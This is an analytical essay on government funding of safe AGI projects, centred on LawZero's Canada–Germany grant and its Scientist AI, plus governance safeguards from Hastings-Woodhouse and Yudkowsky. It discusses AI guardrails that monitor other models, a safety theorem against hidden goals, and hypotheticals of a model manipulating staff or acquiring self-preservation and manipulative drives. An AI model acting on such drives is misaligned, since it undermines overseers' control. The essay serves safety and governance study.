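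Astral Codex Ten defends this approach with the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape that change. The events of 2026 partly support him. Officials considered Hassabis's standards body and ControlAI's bill because both existed when they started looking for answers, but most of the plans got no further than being considered.

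The planners seem to recognise that governments may want something less ambitious. *Additional research for Plan A* invites others to write plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out. An advocate of a safe AGI project could write one in which a government takes over only part of the work, such as the monitored data centres. The monitoring technology is also worth requesting before the next incident, because a ban, a treaty and a joint project would all need it. None could start on time if developers began work on it only after governments had agreed.

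## Following one case: how LawZero won public money

LawZero, the non-profit laboratory that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, has come closer than anyone else to winning public money for a safe AGI project. In fifteen months it went from about $30 million in donations to a promise of up to 300 million Canadian dollars (about $215 million) from Canada and Germany. The full amount would be roughly twice the combined budgets of Britain's Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI.

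### From donations to a letter of intent

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with more than a dozen researchers. Its first backers included the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, a research funder that Eric Schmidt founded. TRT World reported Bengio saying that LawZero would demonstrate its method in order to "convince either donors or governments or AI labs" to pay for training at frontier scale. He thought that scale was necessary because a monitoring AI must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors.

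In December 2025 Canada and Germany formed a Digital Alliance, which Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025) presents as a way to "drive productivity and competitiveness". On 14 February 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, signed a joint declaration on AI in Munich. It dealt mainly with computing infrastructure, commercial research and training. According to Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), it also identified LawZero's work as a "potential area for future cooperation".

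Journalists treated the declaration as industrial and foreign policy. *Bridging the Atlantic*, from heise online, described it as an attempt to depend less on American and Chinese AI and as a response to the Trump administration's treatment of its allies.

Five days later Solomon said that Canada had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff and had won a major grant from the Gates Foundation, but could not yet say how much public money it was seeking. So Canada agreed in principle before anyone had publicly named an amount. It also agreed five months before LawZero published its main safety argument, so if a demonstration persuaded the government, it took place in private.

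### What the governments promised

The two ministers announced the money on 16 September 2026 at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. Canada's share is 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany's is €100 million. *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, a news agency report in Unternehmen-Heute, describes the German share as half. But TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* values it at more than 160 million Canadian dollars, which would bring the total to slightly over 300 million Canadian dollars. The difference is probably due to rounding.

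Germany's money will support research and development at a new LawZero office in Berlin. LawZero (2026) said the total funding would also pay for a larger research team and computing infrastructure. It will build a dedicated computing facility in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C, but it did not say how much of the money it would spend on chips.

LawZero wrote "up to" in both the headline and the text, so 300 million is the maximum. Some coverage omitted this, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that LawZero had "secured" the full sum. When a grant has a maximum, later payments often depend on costs, results or future budgets. But the announcement included no payment schedule, milestones or grant conditions, and neither government appears to have published an agreement. Outsiders cannot tell, then, whether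 a government could stop paying if LawZero dropped its safety aims, or whether it could press LawZero to produce something more commercial.

LawZero has an independent board, chaired by Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation. Its board and advisory council include two former prime ministers, Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and Stefan Löfven of Sweden. According to BetaKit, LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure. Resisting that pressure will be harder if governments provide seven times as much money as its first donors did.

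### What LawZero is trying to build

Developers usually train a chatbot first to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. Bengio thinks this can give an AI goals that nobody chose. It may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from imitating people, and may learn to manipulate them from seeking their approval. His alternative is Scientist AI, which would predict and explain the world without wanting to change it. Wiblin, interviewing him in 2026, compared Scientist AI to a weather model, which has no preference for sun or rain.

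The system would work in three stages:

1. Software labels the training data. If a website states that a drug is safe, the software records that the website *claimed* this. It treats only things like direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running programs as facts.
2. A model called the Predictor learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true. To explain why the website made its claim, it has to consider whether the drug really is safe as well as other explanations, such as a paid advertisement. On hard questions, a second model proposes intermediate steps and the Predictor estimates the probability of each one.
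3. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail asks the Predictor how much the answer would increase the risk of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

The same guardrail could check another company's AI. For example, if an AI agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the risk and the guardrail could block the installation.

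The most important rule is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. Without this rule, it could improve its score by making its own forecasts come true. For example, if it predicted that a bank would fail, frightened customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure. LawZero would therefore train each Predictor on a fixed dataset. Researchers could later add the observed effects of its answers to the data for a new Predictor, but only as ordinary facts to explain.

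### The safety argument of July 2026

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They define a dangerous Predictor as one that, even behind the guardrail, raises the risk of a chosen harm by more than a chosen limit. Their main theorem is:

*chance of getting a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R*

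To define *R*, they group all the Predictors that could exist before training by how far each one's answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction within a group. In an invented example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

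They expect *R* to be tiny because causing a complicated harm takes many errors in the same direction. In one of their examples, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume the errors are independent. This matters because a model's errors often share a cause. A Predictor that wrongly treated flattery as harmless might make most of the 10,000 errors at once, and the chance of that one mistake could be much closer to 1%.

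They expect *C* to be small because training doesn't reward the Predictor for causing harm, so training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. But they acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate *C* or *R* in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar accuracy, but failing to find any would not prove it.

The argument also depends on several other conditions:

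- Nobody has chosen the data or the system's starting assumptions in order to steer its predictions.
- The data contain enough information to recognise the danger. An honest Predictor can still miss a hazard that its data don't reveal.
- Answers that each add an acceptable amount of risk do not add up to an unacceptable one.
- Engineers can build the labelling software. The paper lists what it must do but provides no finished method.

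Even if all these conditions hold, the theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

This is a good basis for a research grant because it shows a sponsor which assumptions to test. But the paper reports no experiments on a trained Scientist AI and leaves testing its main assumptions to future work, so this is not yet evidence that a working system would be safe.

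### Whether it can stay free of goals and still compete

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in practice and in theory, and that even a successful version would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents.

A user could ask a very good Predictor which of a thousand plans is most likely to make a company dominant, carry out that plan, and then ask again. The Predictor would still have no goals, but the user and a few lines of code would have made it part of an agent. The guardrail should block the most harmful plans if its designers specified the right harms and the user can't remove it.

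Bengio now puts less weight on the absence of agency. When Wiblin suggested that Scientist AI was more compatible with agency than people had appreciated, Bengio agreed and said he could have explained this better. In its July summary of the safety argument, LawZero (2026) said its researchers were already working on agentic versions, which would have any goals in separate code that people can inspect.

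LawZero has a commercial reason to do this, since many customers want AI that not only estimates probabilities but also completes tasks. But the July theorem would not cover the resulting agent, so LawZero would need a new safety argument for the product most likely to compete with the leading companies' products.

A guardrail for other companies' models avoids some of this competition, but by Bengio's standard it has to be as smart as the models it checks. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about as much on computing every four or five days as Canada and Germany have committed in total. LawZero would need a much more efficient method, help from a large company or far more public money. It would also need AI companies to use the guardrail, which the funding announcement does not require.

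### Why the ministers paid

The funding announcement included statements by Bengio, Solomon, Wildberger and Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister. Their reasons overlap, but the emphasis differs.

| | Safety | Sovereignty | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon | AI "built safely, responsibly" | Canada's own AI capacity, "on Canadian terms" | Homegrown innovation |
| Joly | Responsible development | Domestic capacity | Good jobs and competitive industries |
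| Wildberger | An alternative to "potentially uncontrollable" AI agents | Technological sovereignty | Research in Canada and Europe |
| Bengio | Risks that "multiply and accelerate" | Technological sovereignty for both countries | None |

None of the three ministers mentioned extinction, AGI or superintelligence. Bengio has warned for years that uncontrolled AI could wipe out humanity, and on the day of the announcement, TVN24 reports, he said he wanted his children and grandchildren to have a future. He and his colleagues first proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and the paper's announcement describes the system as a possible "foundation for safe superintelligence". The governments described it more modestly, as a trustworthy AI that could supervise other models and speed up science. Bengio helped them by mentioning sovereignty in his own statement.

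The ministers were interested in sovereignty before they were interested in LawZero, since their alliance was about competitiveness from the start. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June gave them another reason to want AI that Washington could not cut off. The spending also suits both countries, because Germany is paying for research in Germany and LawZero's computers will be in Canada.

Sovereignty and industrial policy probably made the money available, and its approach to safety probably helped LawZero win it. If the ministers had wanted only jobs and independence, they could have funded a company with products to sell. LawZero's main attraction was a new approach to safety, led by one of the world's best-known AI researchers. This judgement is based on public statements, and the ministers may have been more frightened in private than they would admit in a press release.

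The AI incidents of 2026 probably helped, but they cannot explain Canada's first decision, because its letter of intent came before the Mythos disclosure and the attack on Hugging Face. By September ministers were under more pressure to respond. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called for a global body to oversee AI two days before the announcement. On the day of the announcement, Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the leading companies to discuss slowing down. LawZero already had a plan and a letter of intent, so it was an easy project to announce.

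Other advocates will find some of LawZero's advantages hard to copy. Bengio has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and founded a major research institute in the city where he was asking for help. He also asked for little besides money. Canada and Germany did not have to restrict any company, share control of a powerful weapon or accept that a rival might reach AGI first. MacAskill's joint project would require such sacrifices, and LawZero's success is very weak evidence that governments would make them.

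LawZero may soon have to ask for more money. At the staff costs that Juijn and colleagues assumed for their European institute, employing 200 people would use up the whole commitment in less than two years, even if LawZero bought no chips. When LawZero returns to the two governments, they can reasonably ask to see the demonstration that Bengio promised in 2025.

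## Keeping safety first after the money is granted

Canada and Germany have agreed to fund LawZero, but a grant does not determine what a project will be doing five years later. By then the sponsor may want something else, and the staff will probably want to continue regardless of the evidence. The people who first argued for the project may have no say. Szilard, who had argued for the Manhattan Project, had very little say once it was under way, and it continued after Germany had stopped being a threat.

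### Why the sponsor and the staff may drift

The person who pays for a job (the principal) often has different aims from the person who does it (the agent), and the agent knows more about the job. Economists call this the "principal-agent problem". A homeowner who can't tell whether the roof needs replacing has this problem with a roofer.

In a state AGI project, voters would rely on the government, the government on a director, and the director on engineers, who see what a new model can do before anyone else. Bad news can get lost at every step without anyone lying. For example, an engineer who has spent three years on a model may sincerely find the evidence against it unconvincing. The advocate is in a weaker position than any of them because they have no contract to enforce and usually no right to see the results.

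The sponsor is also hard to hold to its commitments. A government can sincerely promise to stop if the work becomes dangerous, and later find a reason not to. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A statute is harder to remove because both houses of Congress have to vote for repeal, but a Congress that believed China was months from AGI might well repeal it.

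### Seven features for a centralised project

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse tried to design around these problems in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, after interviewing experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the US government should take over AGI development, and asks how to make it less dangerous if it does. She announces four priorities for such a project but sets out only three:

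- keep assessing how hard alignment is, and whether the project will solve it in time;
- keep the option of giving up the attempt to build AGI quickly;
- plan from the start for what happens once AGI exists.

Seven features are supposed to make these priorities last.

| Feature | What it should prevent | Does it need new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports and a process for dissent | Leaders learning of a danger too late | Yes, to protect whistleblowers |
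| Rules for pausing | Work continuing after someone has seen a danger | No |
| A board that approves each major step | Leaders accepting too much risk to stay ahead | Yes, to make its decisions binding |
| Separate audit and risk-monitoring teams | Staff judging the safety of their own work | Perhaps, for a special inspector general |
| An office for intelligence and crisis planning | A race against a rival who is not close, or improvised diplomacy | No |
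| A project to develop ways of verifying treaties | Being unable to stop because nobody can check the rival | No |
| A plan for research done by AI | Research moving too fast for people to supervise | No |

A president could probably set up the features marked "no" by order. A later president could abolish them in the same way.

Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and each time they increased "effective compute" by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. OpenAI's safety framework at the time required new tests after every doubling, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy a system that the United States set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, the system cut the time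 for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The request would go to one designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, so a saboteur could hold up training for only an hour or so. The board would make the final decision on restarting. Making it easier to stop than to restart seems right when some mistakes may be irreversible.

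The board would also vote before the project trained a large model, refined it, used it internally or gave it access to new systems. Before each vote, the engineers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. The Manhattan Project had no oversight this strong. Four physicists advised its Interim Committee in 1945, but they were not full members and the committee could ignore their advice.

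Her main model for appointing the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Department of Energy has to respond to this board's recommendations but can refuse them, so she wants Congress to give the AGI board binding authority.

She would require a supermajority for risky steps, and the wording would matter. If the board had five members and the rule were two-thirds, four members would have to agree, including at least one from outside the president's party. But if the president left two seats empty, the three remaining members could all come from one party, and two of them could approve anything. Congress could close this gap by requiring four votes regardless of how many members were in office, and empty seats would then stop the project.

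The intelligence office would be separate from the people building AGI because the builders would have a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. For example, the project accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere.

A sponsor should know before signing that following these rules could stop the project. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them, so pauses are likely to be necessary.

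### Yudkowsky's stricter standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote an earlier list in 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would need. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes levels from "token" to "excellent" for each dimension. The table gives the level he considers adequate.

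| Dimension | Adequate level |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is. |
| Research closure | Everyone accepts secrecy, and people learn only what their work requires. |
| Operational security | Even a major government could not steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort. |
| Common good commitment | Leaders are committed to everyone's long-term good, and avoiding harm to humanity comes before their other plans. |
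| Alignment mindset | The technical leader can invent new and deep safety measures, and has almost unlimited influence inside the project. |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else. |

He thought no project in 2017 came close. He also claimed that persuading one more government or rich organisation to start a project will, by default, produce one with an inadequate understanding of alignment, which is his most uncomfortable claim for an advocate. Leaders who lack that understanding can't tell useful caution from empty statements about safety, so they don't realise they lack it. He warned against trying to create a single global Manhattan Project, because the attempt would just add a more dangerous competitor.

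Yudkowsky also thought that getting this right essentially required trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, though he did not rule out a project led by Paul Christiano. No government could accept that standard, and outsiders could not check it. The worry behind it is more persuasive, because Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would therefore choose board members for their knowledge of those risks rather than their machine learning publications.

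Both want strong security, people with final authority who understand the danger, and a project that can spend a long time on alignment if it proves hard. They differ on whom to trust when the board and the engineers disagree. She gives the board the final decision. He would let technical leaders prepare to erase the AI in case the board suddenly decided to publish it. A project could have reckless engineers, which her arrangement protects against, or a reckless board, which his does.

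Yudkowsky adds that if a secretive laboratory merges with a more open one, the combined project is only as secure as the open one. A government that merged several companies would therefore have to bring them all up to the strictest company's standard before they shared anything.

### How a sponsor could undo each commitment

A written order of priorities gives staff and courts something to cite when aims conflict, but many charters list aims without ranking them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a purpose rather than for particular beneficiaries. The trustees must ensure that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission, which leaves open what happens when it can't do both. Even a clear ranking can disappear in a redraft, as the word "safely" did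 from OpenAI's mission statement. A sponsor can also keep the wording but argue that the greatest threat to safety is a rival building AGI first.

Stopping rules are more specific. They state in advance what evidence would halt the work, such as a test in which a model guides an amateur through making a bioweapon. A sponsor could weaken a rule by raising the threshold, choosing an easier test, treating an unclear result as a pass or adding an exception. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 let the company lower its required safeguards if a less careful developer was outpacing it, and a government would be tempted to make the same exception for China. The rule is harder to evade if the project has to prove that a model is safe, because unclear evidence then stops the work too.

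Outside evaluators can check whether the project is following its rules if they can see the models and the unpublished results. But a state could classify their findings, restrict their access on security grounds or choose more lenient evaluators next time. American law partly addresses this problem at the defence department, where the secretary must send Congress the inspector general's findings twice a year and publish them within 60 days, leaving out anything that would endanger national security. Evaluators of an AGI project could have the same right to have their findings sent to Congress, and a budget that the project's director doesn't control.

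A sponsor can't repeal a veto that another government holds, such as one enforced by the kill switches and divided model weights in MacAskill's note for Forethought. But with current technology a model normally has to be decrypted to run, and someone inside a data centre might copy it then. Soldiers could disconnect the kill switches in the American data centres, and the United States could use what its engineers had learned to train another model. All this would take time, so the allies might get some warning, but they could not count on preventing it.

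Employees may be the only people who know that something is wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse would let them take technical concerns to a panel outside their chain of command, through a representative so that they could stay anonymous. Government agencies have similar procedures, and most forbid retaliation against people who use them, but managers have occasionally retaliated anyway. US law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. A determined sponsor could still classify the evidence, or revoke an employee's security clearance and claim that this was routine.

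Releasing money by milestone restrains the project more than it restrains the sponsor, which can waive a milestone or replace a safety result with a performance target. The arrangement works better when several funders decide separately. Milestones also give staff a reason to hide bad results, because they could lose their jobs if a test fails. A sponsor could reduce this temptation by continuing to pay for salaries and safety research during a pause and withholding only the money for the next training run.

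### Seven tests

A determined government could defeat any of these commitments, but defeating several at once would take longer and need more people to cooperate. An advocate or a minister can compare proposals by asking:

1. Priority: does a binding document rank safety above speed, profit and national advantage?
2. Stopping: does it specify what evidence would stop the work, and does unclear evidence count?
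3. Evaluation: can evaluators whom the project did not choose inspect its models and report what they find?
4. Veto: can anyone other than the main sponsor stop a training run?
5. Staff: can employees report a danger outside the project without losing their jobs?
6. Money: does payment for a more capable model depend on evidence that it will be safe?
7. Change: does the sponsor need anyone else's consent to weaken these terms?

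| Test | US commission, 2024 | MacAskill's joint project | LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | Unmet | Partly met | Partly met |
| Stopping | Unmet | Partly met | Unknown |
| Evaluation | Unmet | Unmet | Unknown |
| Veto | Unmet | Partly met | Probably met |
| Staff | Unmet | Unmet | Unknown |
| Money | Unmet | Unmet | Unknown |
| Change | Unmet | Partly met | Unknown |

The commission recommended racing to AGI, which puts speed and national advantage first. Its recommendation did not include the other six protections. Congress could have added them to a bill, but legislators who accepted the commission's reason for the project would have had little motive to do so.

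The purpose of MacAskill's draft treaty is to build "safe, secure and beneficial" AGI, but it has no rule for when these aims conflict with speed. He says the project will follow a responsible scaling policy, which would need two-thirds of the votes to pass. The stopping rule would presumably be in that policy, but nobody has written the policy yet. No outsider would inspect the project, although it would inspect its members' own large training runs. The kill switches and divided weights are in his proposal but not in the draft treaty. Amendments need two-thirds of the votes, which would restrain the United States only if the treaty also fixed the US share of the votes.

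Allied negotiators could fix much of this by adding a few pages to the treaty. MacAskill already proposes selling some of the shares in stages to pay for successive training runs, so the treaty could, for example, forbid each sale until outside evaluators have accepted the safety case for the next model. The United States could still offer to pay for the run itself, however.

LawZero is harder to judge because its funding agreement does not appear to be public. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says he founded it "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives". This puts safety above profit but does not address national advantage, which matters more to its new sponsors. The Government of Canada says the alliance with Germany focuses on "delivering real capability and shared economic benefit", whereas LawZero believes AI should be a global public good. These aims would conflict if LawZero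 wanted to share a safety method with a country that Canada or Germany considered a competitor.

Bengio seems to expect such conflicts. Fortune (2026) reports that he said the board will face difficult decisions about whom to work with and how to share the research, and that it should help prevent the technology from becoming "a tool of domination". The board could presumably stop a training run that the governments wanted, so LawZero probably passes the veto test. But LawZero (2026) gave its first directors the job of protecting the mission and also made fundraising one of their priorities for the year, so they may find it hard to refuse a government whose next payment they need.

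These gaps are less dangerous at LawZero than they would be in a crash programme, because LawZero does not yet train AI at frontier scale, though Bengio has said he will need to. The two governments could publish the agreement now, and add a stopping rule and outside evaluation before they pay for frontier-scale training.

### Whether anyone would accept such terms

An official could reply that no government will pay for a project that other people can stop. MacAskill takes this seriously and puts political feasibility first among the qualities he wants in a project. An advocate who agrees with the official might drop the conditions, get the project approved and try to improve it from the inside, much as Hassabis chose to build trust at Google instead of relying on binding safeguards.

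But a project without the conditions may not be the one the advocate wanted. It could become the extra competitor that Yudkowsky warned about, with public money and military protection. How much this matters depends on how much the conditions reduce the chance of approval and improve the project.

*Illustrative calculation, with invented figures.*

| | No conditions | Strict conditions |
|---|---|---|
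| Chance that the sponsor agrees | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that an approved project keeps safety first | 20% | 60% |
| Overall chance of a safe project | 4% | 6% |
| Overall chance of an unsafe project | 16% | 4% |

In this example, strict conditions halve the chance of approval, but they make a safe project more likely and an unsafe one much less likely. If they cut the chance of approval further, to 5%, the chance of a safe project would be 3%, down from 4% without conditions, and the chance of an unsafe one would be 2%, down from 16%. That still looks worthwhile unless doing nothing is nearly as dangerous as an unsafe project.

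Some conditions are also easy for a sponsor to accept. A minister can present required reports, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluation as ordinary good management. A foreign veto is much harder to defend, and a small national laboratory that trains no frontier models doesn't need one. But a project that intends to build AGI needs at least a stopping rule and someone outside the government who must consent to any change to it.

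The best time to ask for these commitments is before the first payment, in the same law or contract that provides the money. A sponsor who thinks AGI is far away gives up little by promising to stop, and the advocate can still withhold public support and the researchers who have agreed to join. If the stopping rule is dropped during negotiations, the advocate should be prepared to oppose the project.
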